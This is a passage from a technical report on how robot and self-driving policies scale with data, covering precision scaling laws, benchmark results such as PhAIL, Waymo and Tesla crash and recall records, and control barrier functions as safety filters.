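with a = 0.76 for rubbish and 0.72 for drinks, so a tenfold cut in the gap would take about 21 or 25 times as many kinds of object. An exponential curve, in which each added object removes a fixed share of the remaining gap, fitted better on both tasks.

Wu and colleagues call this saturation, and contrast it with the unbounded growth that they think a power law implies. But a power law for the gap is bounded too, because the gap only shrinks towards zero. An exponential shrinks much faster once X is large, so their best-fitting curve is more encouraging for scaling than a power law would be. The team also fitted a curve that levels off short of a perfect score, which would be bad for scaling. It fitted better than the power law for rubbish, about equally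 well for drinks, and worse than the exponential for both. They tested only five values of X, none above 16, so the results cannot show what would happen at 100. Even if the power law is right, the uncertainty in a means that cutting the gap tenfold could take 10 to 120 times as many kinds of object.

The same experiment shows how much a design change can achieve without more data. When the team replaced the box with a text instruction and kept the demonstrations and the rest of the policy the same, scores on the rubbish task fell from about 90 per cent to below 50, even though the text version was tested only on familiar objects, which should have helped it. The box is a hand-designed stage between seeing and moving, and it adds a new way for the policy to fail. When the researchers deleted the box from 60 per cent of frames, the average score on the two tasks fell from 89 to 26. Giving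 the policy a permanent copy of the first frame, with the target marked, kept the score at 81.

### The cost of precision

A robot may fail even with a familiar object because the task leaves little room for error. Xu and colleagues kept the network and training method fixed and varied how precise a movement had to be.

They simulated an arm with one camera on a stand and another on its wrist. In the main task, the arm had to put a square peg into a square hole with 4 to 10 millimetres of clearance. In two other tasks, it had to stack slender blocks and roll a ball into a distant circle. The policies learned by behaviour cloning from successful demonstrations by a scripted or trained controller. The team did more than 100 training runs, each taking about 20 hours of processor time.

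They judged each policy by letting it act. A smaller average difference from the expert's actions did not reliably mean more successful insertions, much as better predictions did not reliably mean safer driving. For each clearance, with N demonstrations, the results followed

log(1 − success rate) = −a × log N + b

This is the familiar power law, with the failure rate proportional to N⁻ᵃ. The exponent depended heavily on the clearance:

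| Clearance between peg and hole | Scaling exponent a | Data for a tenfold cut in failures |
|---|---|---|
| 10 mm | 0.72 | 25 times |
| 7 mm | 0.58 | 53 times |
| 6 mm | 0.49 | 110 times |
| 5 mm | 0.35 | 720 times |
| 4 mm | 0.19 | 180,000 times |

A developer with 1,000 demonstrations would need 25,000 to cut failures tenfold at 10 millimetres, and 180 million at 4 millimetres. Stacking was harder still, with an exponent of 0.26 for the widest blocks and 0.06 for the narrowest. The same cut would take 7,000 times as much data for the widest blocks and more than 10¹⁶ times as much for the narrowest.

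The largest of these multiples are very uncertain. Each point on the curves comes from a single training run, and the team averaged the three best success rates measured during that run, which slightly overstates the policy's performance. If the exponent for the narrowest blocks were 0.07 instead of 0.06, the multiple would fall more than a hundredfold, but nobody could collect that much data in either case. In these results, one arm with one training method has exponents that differ by more than a factor of ten between tasks, so a company cannot use an exponent measured on an easy task to forecast a hard one.

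The benefit of more data also depends on the size of the network. In the ball task, a small network's success rate stayed low and showed no clear trend as the team added demonstrations. The scaling law appeared only after the team substantially enlarged the network.

### Why more data stops helping near the limit

Xu and colleagues then asked how many demonstrations a policy needs to reach a chosen success rate at each tolerance P. Their answer is a second law:

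log N = m ÷ (P − c) + n

Here m and n are fitted constants, and c is what they call the limit precision, the finest tolerance the whole system can approach. For the peg task, c was 2.35 millimetres. The difference P − c is the slack left for learning. Halving it doubles the first term on the right, which squares the factor by which that term multiplies the amount of data.

The published constants agree with one another if the logarithms are to base 2. In that case, 90 per cent success would take about 2,300 demonstrations at a clearance of 10 millimetres, 300,000 at 5 millimetres, nearly 30 million at 4 millimetres and about 3 quadrillion at 3 millimetres. The team lists dataset sizes from 200 to 2,000, so the larger figures are extrapolated far beyond the data.

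The number of demonstrations needed probably rises so sharply because the robot lacks information that no demonstration can supply. Suppose the camera images look the same whether the peg is a millimetre too far left or a millimetre too far right. For that image, some demonstrations move right and others move left. More demonstrations would give the network a better estimate of how often each correction occurs, but not which one is needed now. More data therefore reduces only part of the positioning error. When the tolerance is barely larger than the error that remains, the reducible part must shrink to almost nothing, which takes far more demonstrations.

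If this account is right, changing what the robot senses should change the limit, and it did. Without the wrist camera, c rose to 3.85 millimetres, which cut the slack at a clearance of 4 millimetres from 1.65 millimetres to 0.15. Simplifying the task lowered c to 1.00 millimetre, when the team varied only the objects' positions and not their size or orientation. Factories get a similar benefit from clamps and trays that hold every part the same way.

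Training on a different expert lowered c to 1.27 millimetres. The original expert made two small corrections at the mouth of the hole before it pushed the peg in. The view before a correction can look much like the view before the push, but the right action differs, so the network was trained on conflicting examples. The replacement expert pushed the peg straight in. It succeeded only about half the time at 5 millimetres, compared with 98 per cent for the original, but the team trained only on its successes, which were less ambiguous.

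This makes it harder to teach robots careful habits, because a person demonstrating an insertion with expensive parts, or near someone's hand, would pause and check as the first expert did. Xu and colleagues note that a policy with a longer memory of its recent actions could resolve the ambiguity without giving up the corrections. Training only on clean successes also leaves out examples of recovery, and the driving studies found that policies need them.

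The evidence for an exact limit is weaker than the evidence that tight tolerances require more data. The team tested no clearance below 4 millimetres, so it did not observe a policy reach the limit and stop improving. The fit is close, but it assumes that c is the same for every target, because the team searched for the single value that best fitted three target success rates at once. All the experiments used behaviour cloning in simulation, and simulators do not model contact reliably. The policy received images and the arm's position but no force measurements, whereas a person can fit a key into a lock by feel.

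For a given system, some targets may be unreachable with any amount of data, and others may require an impractical amount. Engineers can still reach them by changing the system, for example by using a better camera. A better camera would also help a robot keep to an explicit distance limit, since that also depends on knowing where things are.

### What half a million hours bought

Generalist's results with GEN-1 look very different. The company adapted GEN-1 to each task with about one hour of robot data and compared it with GEN-0, its predecessor from November 2025, and with a version of GEN-0 that had no pretraining.

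| Task | GEN-0 without pretraining | GEN-0 | GEN-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servicing robot vacuum cleaners | 2% | 50% | 99% |
| Folding boxes | 13% | 81% | 99% |
| Packing phones | 42% | 62% | 99% |
| Average | 19% | 64% | 99% |

GEN-1's half a million hours of pretraining data included no robots, so in that single hour the model had to learn both the task and how to control a robot's body.

Between the two models, average failures fell from 36 per cent to 1 per cent in five months. It is not known how much of this came from more data and computation, because Generalist also changed its pretraining methods, added reinforcement learning and human guidance, and altered how the model produces actions when it runs. The company says GEN-1 is more accurately called a system than a model. The first two columns make a cleaner comparison because they differ mainly in pretraining. Between them, failures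 fell by a little more than half, from 81 to 36 per cent. These figures can't be used to calculate a scaling exponent, because that would require several models that differ only in the amount of data.

Control software alone can change such results. In *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark*, Laurente-Ticong describes a Robocurve test in which OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra directed real robot arms to stand three bottles upright. The model succeeded in five of ten attempts at first, and in all ten when given new tools for adjusting speed and sending several commands at once. The median time fell from 16.6 minutes to 4. Ten attempts is a small sample, but chance alone would produce a gap in success that large only about three times in 100.

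GEN-1's performance does not refute the precision results either. Xu and colleagues trained each policy from scratch on one task, by imitation alone, while GEN-1 started from a very large dataset of human movement and also learned from its own attempts. Generalist also chose which tasks to report, and acknowledges that some others did not reach 99 per cent.

A success rate of 99 per cent can still mean frequent failures. GEN-1 folds a box in about 12 seconds, so a robot working without a break would attempt about 300 boxes an hour and fail on about three. The success rate must be above 99 per cent for packing blocks, because the robot packed more than 1,800 in a row without help, but a run without failures only puts an upper limit on the failure rate.

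GEN-1.5 followed in August 2026 and needs even less data for a new task. A person records one demonstration of 3 to 12 seconds, and the model tries the task immediately, without further training. It succeeded 59 per cent of the time on average across ten tasks, according to Bai (2026), in *Il robot impara gesti osservando per pochi secondi*. After ten small training steps on five minutes of data per task, the average rose to 83 per cent. The tasks were simple and short, according to Generalist AI's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners*. Physical Intelligence's π0.7 was similarly flexible but unreliable in April, when it loaded an air fryer only after step-by-step coaching.

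GEN-1.5 can learn from a single demonstration. Generalist did not train it to do this, and Bai reports that the company cannot say exactly why the model can. This supports the view that scale produces abilities nobody programmed. But engineers will struggle to predict when an ability they cannot explain will fail. A single safe demonstration also shows the robot a path that works without showing how far it could stray from that path before hitting something.

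### The same arm with a human at the controls

Companies usually test their own models on tasks they have picked. Positronic Robotics runs PhAIL (Physical AI Leaderboard), a public test on a real robot arm. The arm moves wooden spoons, towels, scissors and batteries from one bin to another. The organisers trained four publicly available models on the same 13 hours of demonstrations, using each developer's standard recipe. A scheduler picked the model for each session at random, and the operator did not know which one was running. People also operated the same arm by remote control to provide a human baseline.

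Arkhangelskiy (2026), in *PhAIL*, scores each model by average time per item. An item that the robot loses for good counts as 240 seconds, so failures and slowness both raise the average. The human average divided by the model's gives its share of human throughput. The results from May 2026 were:

| Controller | Average time per item | Share of human throughput | Sessions ended by a safety stop |
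|---|---|---|---|
| Human, by remote control | 10.5 s | 100% | not given |
| π0.5 (Physical Intelligence) | 77.7 s | 13.8% | 4.2% |
| GR00T N1.6 (NVIDIA) | 77.2 s | 13.3% | 4.2% |
| ACT | 100.9 s | 10.5% | 2.0% |
| SmolVLA (Hugging Face) | 165.8 s | 6.4% | 18.6% |

The best models were about seven times slower than a person using the same arm. Epoch AI estimates that robots are generally 3 to 10 times slower than humans. It does not regard speed as the main obstacle to using robots, because a machine can make up for being slow by working 20 hours a day.

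A throughput of 13.8 per cent is compatible with GEN-1's success rate of 99 per cent, because the 13.8 per cent compares speeds. GR00T placed an item within 30 seconds 51 per cent of the time, and π0.5 did so 47 per cent of the time. PhAIL did not test GEN-1. Three of the four models it tested come from designs first published in 2025, and the fourth, ACT, dates from 2023. Generalist tuned its system to reach high reliability on each task it reported, while PhAIL's organisers deliberately tuned nothing. The 99 per cent therefore shows what a specialist company can get from its own model on selected tasks, while PhAIL's results are closer to what a buyer would get by downloading a model and following its instructions.

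Small changes to the equipment also affected PhAIL's results. GR00T's completion rate differed by 22 percentage points depending on whether the camera and the bin were on the same side or opposite sides, a larger difference than the gap between GR00T and π0.5. A success rate measured in one arrangement may therefore not carry over to another, even in the same room.

Most published tests are too small to detect differences like these. Arkhangelskiy surveyed 13 papers on robot models and found that they typically ran 10 to 20 trials per condition and reported no margins of error. Measuring one success rate to within five percentage points takes about 380 trials. Distinguishing two policies whose success rates differ by five points takes 600 to 1,500 pairs of trials if each trial is scored only as a success or a failure. Twenty trials are too few to reliably distinguish a 90 per cent success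 rate from 95 per cent, let alone 99 from 99.9.

Averages across tasks can also mislead. Understanding Robots examined RoboDojo, a simulated test with 42 tasks on which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra briefly ranked first. Astra did very well on tasks that required general knowledge, such as arranging number tiles to form the largest possible number, and badly on precise ones, such as putting tubes in a rack. The best specialised robot models had the opposite strengths, so a few more precision tasks could have changed the winner. This pattern fits Xu and colleagues' view that coping with new situations and moving precisely are largely separate abilities, and that progress in one need not bring progress in the other.

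### Failed tasks and harmful ones

Nearly all these figures measure whether the robot finished its task. In the peg experiments, a peg that stops gently beside the hole and one that jams hard against its edge both count as failures. When GEN-1 folds a box badly, it wastes a piece of cardboard, but the same 1 per cent failure rate would be intolerable if each failure injured someone. A robot can also hit something on the way to its goal and still be counted as successful.

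The exponents therefore describe how quickly unfinished tasks become rarer, and harmful events could follow a different curve. If a policy mostly fails by hesitating or dropping things, more data could remove those failures without preventing a rare violent movement. It could also remove both if they come from the same errors in locating objects. None of these studies reports failures by severity at different dataset sizes, so they cannot show which of these outcomes occurs.

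PhAIL's safety stops come closest to measuring danger. The operator could intervene only by stopping the robot, and did so in 22 of 118 sessions for SmolVLA, 7 of 165 for π0.5, 7 of 165 for GR00T and 3 of 151 for ACT. ACT was slower than the two leading models, π0.5 and GR00T, but needed no more stops, though the counts are too close to rank the three. Because a stop prevents the accident the operator expects, the count depends on the operator's judgement and does not show how much harm would have followed.

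Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, measured damage more directly in November 2026. Laurente-Ticong describes how it had nine language models write code to control a simulated humanoid robot. All nine steered the robot around the packages in a warehouse without moving any. They did much worse at handling objects, placing only five dishes in the rack in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher. In a separate experiment, the testers told each model that a dish was fragile, but seven of the nine broke it at least once, including GPT-6.2 Astra, which had the highest overall score.

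## What the record of driverless taxis shows

Driverless taxis have driven far enough on public roads for researchers to count injuries directly. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, drove 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel up to the end of June 2026, most of them in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area and Los Angeles. Tesla and Zoox, which Amazon owns, have much shorter records. Waymo's crash rate is the best evidence so far that a system built largely from learned models can be safer than human drivers. Its recalls show what such a system still gets wrong after that much driving.

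### Waymo's crash rate

Waymo compares its crashes with the number it would have had at the rate of human drivers in the same areas. It includes crashes that other people caused. The approximate counts behind its published percentages are:

| Kind of crash | Waymo | Expected at the human rate | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% |
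| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% |

The human baseline combines police records of crashes with state estimates of miles driven in the counties where Waymo operates. It covers passenger vehicles on surface streets, not freeways. Waymo then gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most, because busy districts have more crashes. The baseline for injury crashes is 6.71 per million miles in San Francisco but 1.95 in Phoenix.

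Police never hear about many minor injuries, so Waymo raises the human injury rate, assuming that 32 per cent of injury crashes go unreported. Without this adjustment, its reduction in injury crashes would be about 74 per cent instead of 82. It does not adjust the rates for serious crashes or crashes in which an airbag deploys. Waymo also counts crashed vehicles rather than crashes, because when two human drivers collide, the total mileage includes both cars' miles. Across the United States there are 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles. Comparing a taxi fleet with the lower number would understate the human rate by about 40 per cent.

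The baseline is average driving, which includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers, as well as old cars without modern safety features. It is easier to beat than a sober, attentive driver in a new car. Waymo would like to compare its cars with such drivers too, but nobody records how many miles they drive.

Empty cars also affect the injury figures. Hubbard (2026) reports in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* that nearly half of the miles Waymo now drives in California carry no passenger. A human-driven car always has someone inside who could be hurt, so Waymo's injury count would be somewhat lower even if its cars drove no better. But empty cars can't explain why Waymo had 93 per cent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 86 per cent fewer that injured cyclists.

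The figure for serious crashes is the least precise because it is based on only about three crashes. Allowing for chance alone, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 85 to 99 per cent. Waymo also needs a police report to classify an injury as serious, and marks the case as unknown if it cannot get one in time.

### An independent count

*Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, covers about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024. It reports 68 per cent fewer crashes than human drivers had in the same places. The rates were 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026).

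Deciding which crashes to count was hard because companies had to report almost any contact to the federal regulator during those years. This included a car scraping its underside at the entrance to a car park, which a person would rarely report to the police. The researchers removed duplicates and incidents that were not real crashes, then read each remaining description and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported the crash. They kept 22 per cent of 736 crashes across all companies. Of these, 64 involved a Waymo car with no human driver.

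Such judgements can be wrong, but even if the true number of reportable crashes were twice as high, Waymo's rate would still be 37 per cent below the human one. The results for single cities are less certain. Waymo's rate was 76 per cent lower than the human rate in Phoenix and 35 per cent lower in San Francisco, but 4 per cent higher in Austin, where it had driven little.

The institute found an 81 per cent reduction in injury crashes, almost the same as Waymo's 82 per cent over more than five times as many miles. The methods differ, so the comparison is not a clean measure of progress, but it shows no sign that another 220 million miles changed the ratio much.

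One likely reason is that other drivers cause many of the remaining crashes. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), the paper behind the institute's announcement, reports that Waymo's cars hit another vehicle from behind 91 per cent less often than human drivers did, but were themselves hit from behind only 40 per cent less often. Rear-end crashes make up nearly half of all injury crashes in Waymo's own data. A better driving policy can prevent some of these by braking more predictably, but it cannot make the driver behind pay attention. More training data will therefore barely change the lowest overall injury rate that driverless taxis can reach.

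### What the cars run on

Parts of Waymo's August 2026 account of its design seem to firmly support scaling. Waymo has merged its many small, specialised models into a few large ones, which it says benefit from the same scaling laws as language models. It uses large models to train smaller ones that can run quickly enough on the car's computer.

Other parts of the design supply information that a network would otherwise have to infer from images. Lidar measures distance with laser pulses and captures the shape of the surroundings with millimetre precision. Radar measures speed and works through fog and heavy rain. Detailed maps record what the road normally looks like, so the car's computer can devote more processing to whatever has changed.

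Waymo's cars have a separate validation layer that checks every path the main system proposes against physical limits and traffic law, and acts as a backstop if the path breaks a limit or risks a collision. The layer is a safety filter, but part of it is learned rather than written as formulas, since Waymo describes it as AI-based and says it incorporates reinforcement learning.

The crash record is therefore evidence for a combination of large models, rich sensing, maps, simulation and explicit limits. It does not show how much scale contributed. Waymo's scaling study does not show this either, because it tested one component in simulation. The road totals also do not show how often the validation layer prevented a crash.

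### Hazards that appeared late

Waymo has recalled all or most of its driverless fleet several times since late 2025. It owns the cars, so a recall usually means a software update or a restriction on where they drive.

| Hazard | What the cars did | First event in the recall | Vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped school buses | Stopped or slowed, then drove past | September 2025 | 3,067 |
| Flooded fast roads | Slowed down but did not stop | April 2026 | 3,791 |
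| Freeway construction zones | Passed closure signs or drove between cones | April 2026 | 3,871 |
| Officers directing traffic | Moved off after losing sight of the officer | May 2026 | 4,488 |
| Closed freeway lanes | Entered closed lanes and kept driving | October 2026 | 4,488 |

**School buses.** A software change caused Waymo's cars to sometimes drive past stopped school buses, Waymo told the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle-safety regulator, in the filing published as NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The cars already had a feature to keep them from blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. A new release changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions, and after that a car waiting for a bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus and drove on. In Atlanta, one car stopped at first, then went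 round the front of the bus and along its side, near children who were getting off, NHTSA said when it opened an investigation. Rarity can't explain this fault, because stopped school buses are a daily sight and Waymo had driven more than 127 million miles by the end of September 2025, according to CleanTechnica's *Waymo Safety Hub Update Features Data From 127 Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2025).

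The appropriate rule here is the traffic law that a car must stay stopped while the bus's lights are flashing, and it should override every other feature. Waymo's remedy prioritised staying stopped over keeping out of the way. More ordinary driving data would not have prevented the behaviour, because an update introduced it into an experienced fleet. A minimum-distance constraint would not have helped either, since the cars hit nobody.

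The school district in Austin told NHTSA of five more violations in November, after Waymo had updated the software, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). The NTSB, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, is examining further incidents from January 2026. HeadTopics' *NHTSA Questions Waymo School Bus Fix as New Crash Involving Child* describes one January case in which the car stopped, but drove on after a remote worker mistakenly confirmed that no children were present. A rule inside the car does not help if a person can wrongly override it. In November 2026 NHTSA began to examine whether the remedy had worked, since most of the incidents came after it. Waymo answered that it had received no citations since March, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*.

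*A Third Strike for Waymo on Failed Quick Fixes* repeats Koopman's suspicion about end-to-end training. The recall filing only partly supports it. Waymo's engineers traced the fault to a particular feature and a particular change, but the later violations suggest they had not found every cause.

Flooded roads fit the long-tail account better. Waymo's recall covers software going back to March 2022, but the event that prompted it happened on 20 April 2026, after Waymo had driven more than 220 million miles. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), an empty car on a road with a 40 mph limit detected water that might be too deep, slowed down and kept going.

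The car had detected the hazard and responded wrongly, so a written rule to stop for any water that might be too deep would have prevented this event. The same rule would also make cars stop in fast traffic for many harmless puddles, where they might be hit from behind. A flood requires the same choice as the puddle in Ashok Elluswamy's example, but a mistake could do much more harm. To choose well, a car needs to know how deep the water is, which a camera does not measure when the surface is muddy. Recordings could teach some useful cues, but people misjudge floods too. As an interim remedy, Waymo explicitly limited where and when its cars could drive, using weather controls and map changes to keep them off fast roads that were likely to flood.

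**Construction zones and closed lanes.** Waymo's total mileage is a poor measure of its experience on freeways, where it opened rides to the public only in November 2025 (Knutsson, *Waymo recalls robotaxis over construction-zone risk*). In April 2026, its cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones six times. Waymo restricted freeway driving and made changes, but on 18 May seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes the incidents to software that sometimes failed to recognise the zone and sometimes gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards.

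A car can make this mistake while obeying a distance limit, because freeway cones stand far enough apart for a car to pass between them without coming too close to any of them. An engineer could instead forbid the car from crossing the line that joins neighbouring cones, but the software would first have to recognise that the cones form a barrier. Training on more construction zones should help it do so, but would help with the wrong priorities only if the examples included a closed lane and another hazard at the same time.

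Waymo updated the software and began to resume freeway driving on 25 June. Its cars then entered closed lanes 11 times between 1 October and 9 November, according to AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*. That is about one event per two million miles of all driving, assuming the spring's pace of nearly 4 million miles a week. None caused a collision or an injury, but California barred the cars from its freeways, and Waymo stopped freeway trips across the country. Waymo was still working on a remedy on 20 November, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. Before these events, Waymo had described a layer that checks every path against traffic law, but such a layer can keep a car out of a closed lane only if the car recognises that the lane is closed.

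On 8 May 2026, a police officer directing traffic stopped a Waymo car with a hand signal. Cross traffic then blocked the car's view of the officer. The junction looked clear, so the car moved forward and collided with a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction. The car should have stayed stopped even after it lost sight of the officer. A network could learn this from data, but only if it has a memory and its training examples include officers who pass out of view. A geometric constraint that treated the hidden space as possibly occupied might also have helped, by making the car creep forward slowly enough to stop.

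The same kind of constraint is relevant to a collision in Santa Monica in January 2026, when a Waymo car struck a child near a school. The child ran into the street from behind a double-parked car and had minor injuries, according to NHTSA, which is investigating. The taxi was travelling at about 17 mph in a 25 mph zone, according to HeadTopics. With hard braking of 7 metres per second squared, a car needs about 4 metres to stop from 17 mph and 1.4 metres from 10 mph, plus the distance it covers before the brakes act. A rule that lowered the car's maximum speed beside spaces it couldn't see into could have prevented the collision or made it less severe. But the car would then have to crawl past every row of parked cars, unless the rule applied only near schools at certain hours.

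According to Engadget's *Robotaxis aren't always a smooth ride*, Zoox recalled more than a hundred vehicles in July 2026 because they failed to identify smoke, after one drove into an active emergency. A distance rule that treated every cloud as a solid object would keep a car out of smoke, but it would also stop the car for steam from a manhole. Training on recorded or simulated fires could help a network tell smoke from steam. Of the cases in this section, this is the one where adding deliberately chosen data looks most useful.

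Stopping too readily also causes problems. Engadget cites a TechCrunch investigation that found Waymo's and Zoox's test drivers suffered dozens of injuries in a year, most often from sudden braking, sometimes for debris that was not there. During a blackout in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars stalled at dark traffic lights and held up an emergency vehicle for 40 minutes, according to HeadTopics.

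Most of these events do not appear in the crash rates because nobody was hurt. The cars also share faults, and in each of the three recall reports an estimated 100 per cent of the listed cars had the defect. Seven Waymo cars misread cones and went the wrong way in a single day, whereas a person's mistake would affect only one car. An average over millions of miles does not show how many cars might fail together when something unusual happens.

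### Tesla's short record

Tesla's taxis are the closest thing to a road test of end-to-end learning from cameras, without lidar. The service began in Austin in June 2025 with about a dozen cars, each carrying a human safety monitor. By mid-January 2026, the cars had driven about 800,000 miles and been in 14 reported crashes, or about one every 57,000 miles. Fortune (2026) concluded that human drivers were about four times safer by Tesla's own measure.

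That comparison probably overstates the problem, since companies report minor contacts that people do not. If Tesla's crashes counted at the same rate as those in the IIHS study, which kept 22 per cent, about three of the 14 would remain, or 3.9 per million miles. The human rate in that study was close to this, at 4.06. But Tesla's true share may well be higher, because the regulator stopped requiring reports of many minor incidents in 2025. Three crashes are also far too few to establish a rate, and the monitors may have prevented others.

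Tesla began running taxis without human monitors in Austin in January 2026. Understanding Robots reports that its Texas fleet grew from around 25 driverless cars in April to 181 vehicles registered for the service at the end of July and 578 in a later count. The last two totals may include cars with monitors. At least 158 of the 578 were Cybercabs, which have no steering wheel or pedals. By 2 December Tesla had more than 1,300 taxis across all the states where it operated, according to a crowd-sourced tracker cited in Kothari's *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*. Tesla announced 10 million autonomous miles that day but did not make clear whether the total included supervised driving.

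The driverless miles are fewer. In its safety report of 21 October, Tesla counted 3.11 million since January and no injuries, according to AutoGuide's *NHTSA Reports 8 Tesla Cybercab Crashes, Including One At High Speed*. By Waymo's baseline, human drivers in Austin would have about ten injury crashes over that distance, so Tesla's zero is encouraging if it is accurate. It would not show that Tesla is as safe as Waymo, which would have between one and two at its Austin rate. It would also be almost no evidence about serious injuries, because average human drivers would have about a 59 per cent chance of causing none over that distance.

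These calculations also assume similar roads, but Tesla's taxis keep to slower ones. The median speed before the crash was 1 mph in Tesla's 43 federal reports, and none of the crashes happened on a highway. The injury count depends on which miles Tesla includes. In September a Tesla taxi in Dallas hit a pothole near roadworks at 29 mph, and one of its two riders reported seeking medical care, according to The Machine Record's *A Tesla autonomous vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash*. If a monitor was on board, Tesla's total would exclude the trip and the injury.

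Cybercabs with steering wheels and test drivers had four more crashes in September, including one at 53 mph on a highway in Philadelphia. Tesla withheld the descriptions of all four as confidential business information. Engadget also notes a federal investigation into how Tesla's driving software performs in poor visibility. Training on more camera recordings might teach a network to slow down in fog, but the cameras still could not detect what the fog hides.

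### What a fair comparison would need

Companies must report crashes to NHTSA, but not how far their cars have driven. The IIHS judged ten of Zoox's crashes serious enough for a police report, but could not calculate a crash rate without the mileage. It could calculate a driverless crash rate only for Waymo, which publishes its mileage voluntarily.

Mileage alone would not be enough for a fair comparison between companies, because their services differ. Zoox carries passengers between fixed destinations in Las Vegas and a short list of chosen places in San Francisco. Tesla serves a very large area around San Francisco, but with a driver behind the wheel. A fair comparison would separate supervised from driverless miles and match the type of road, the district and, if possible, the time of day. It would also need public descriptions of every crash and a single definition of which crashes count.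 Teoh and colleagues read each description by hand, a method they call unsustainable as fleets grow.

The useful measure for a particular hazard is failures per encounter. Waymo has said that its updated cars behave better around school buses than human drivers do. Checking this would require knowing how many stopped buses the cars met and how many they passed illegally, along with the same two numbers for human drivers. NHTSA is drafting its first performance standards for automated vehicles, and an article in Streetsblog argues that the standards should directly test unusual situations, including what a car does when its confidence drops.

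Even perfect crash statistics would compare whole fleets, so measuring how much scale contributes to safety would take a separate experiment. Waymo simulates tens of billions of miles, so it could run the same scenes with smaller models, without lidar, or with the validation layer switched off, and count the collisions each time. It could also publish how often the layer blocks a path on real roads and what would probably have happened if the car had taken that path.

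## What explicit constraints guarantee, and on what conditions

Control theorists can prove what an explicit limit achieves under stated conditions, although researchers cannot isolate its contribution from crash records. The proofs apply only if the limit acts on every movement the robot makes, which depends on where engineers put it in the system.

### Where a constraint can enter

Engineers can build a geometric symmetry into a network's structure, so that if the table and everything on it turn by 90 degrees, the planned movement turns by 90 degrees too. Such a network needs fewer demonstrations because it does not have to learn each orientation separately. But symmetry alone does not prevent collisions, because a policy that sweeps the robot's forearm through a glass in one orientation will do the same in every other.

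Training can also include a constraint as a penalty, as in Apple's GIGAFLOW, but this doesn't guarantee that the trained policy will satisfy the constraint at run time. Tölle and colleagues point out the same limitation in SafeVLA, a similar method for vision-language-action models.

A planner or a safety filter can enforce a constraint on every action, because it works while the robot is running. A planner searches only paths that satisfy the constraint. A safety filter corrects the policy's chosen action if necessary, as Waymo's validation layer does with proposed paths. Filters suit end-to-end policies, which have no separate planner to modify, and engineers can add a filter without retraining the network.

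### Staying in the safe set

A limit on position alone can act too late. Suppose a delivery robot is 10 centimetres from a wall, rolling towards it at 1 m/s, and can brake at 2 m/s². It has not touched the wall, but it needs 25 centimetres to stop, so no filter can prevent the collision. *Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019) therefore distinguishes the allowed set, which contains every state that breaks no rule, from a smaller safe set, which contains only states from which the robot can keep obeying the rules. The safe set must be *forward invariant*, meaning that a system that starts in the set stays there.

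One way to find such a set is to choose a backup manoeuvre, such as full braking. For each state x, an engineer works out the smallest clearance that would ever occur if the robot began the manoeuvre there, and calls it h(x). For the robot and the wall,

h = d − v² ÷ (2b)

where d is the distance to the wall, v the speed and b the braking. The robot must keep h at or above zero. (The sign is the reverse of the earlier convention, g(x) ≤ 0, so a positive h means there is room to spare.)

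A real robot also takes time to react and measures distance imperfectly. With a delay of 0.1 seconds and a possible sensing error of 5 centimetres, the distance it needs grows from 0.25 to 0.40 metres:

| Part of the distance | At 1 m/s | At 2 m/s | At 1 m/s with half the braking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Braking, v² ÷ (2b) | 0.25 m | 1.00 m | 0.50 m |
| Travel during the delay | 0.10 m | 0.20 m | 0.10 m |
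| Sensing error | 0.05 m | 0.05 m | 0.05 m |
| Total | 0.40 m | 1.25 m | 0.65 m |

The last column could describe a wet floor. If the engineers assumed a dry floor, the robot would start to brake at 0.40 metres and could hit the wall at about 0.7 m/s. The proof that 0.40 metres is enough would still be valid, but its assumption about how quickly the robot can slow down would be false.

### Control barrier functions

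Braking at the last moment keeps a robot safe, but the motion is abrupt. A *control barrier function* is a function h that lets a filter act earlier and more gently. The filter permits an action only if

rate of change of h ≥ −α × h

where α is a positive number that the engineer chooses. Far from the limit, h may fall quickly. Near the limit it may fall only slowly, and at the limit it may not fall at all.

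Suppose an arm accepts speed commands, h is its distance from a shelf, and α is 2 per second. At half a metre the arm may approach at up to 1 m/s, at 10 centimetres at up to 0.2 m/s, and at zero it may not approach. Under this rule, h can shrink no faster than an exponential curve that approaches zero without reaching it. If a knock pushes the arm 2 centimetres past the limit, h becomes negative and the same condition requires the arm to back away at 4 centimetres per second or more.

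A larger α allows faster work close to obstacles but requires harder braking. An arm that follows the limit exactly must decelerate at α times its speed, which at 1 m/s is 2 m/s² for α = 2 and 10 m/s² for α = 10. If the motors cannot brake that hard, h must include a braking distance, as it did for the delivery robot.

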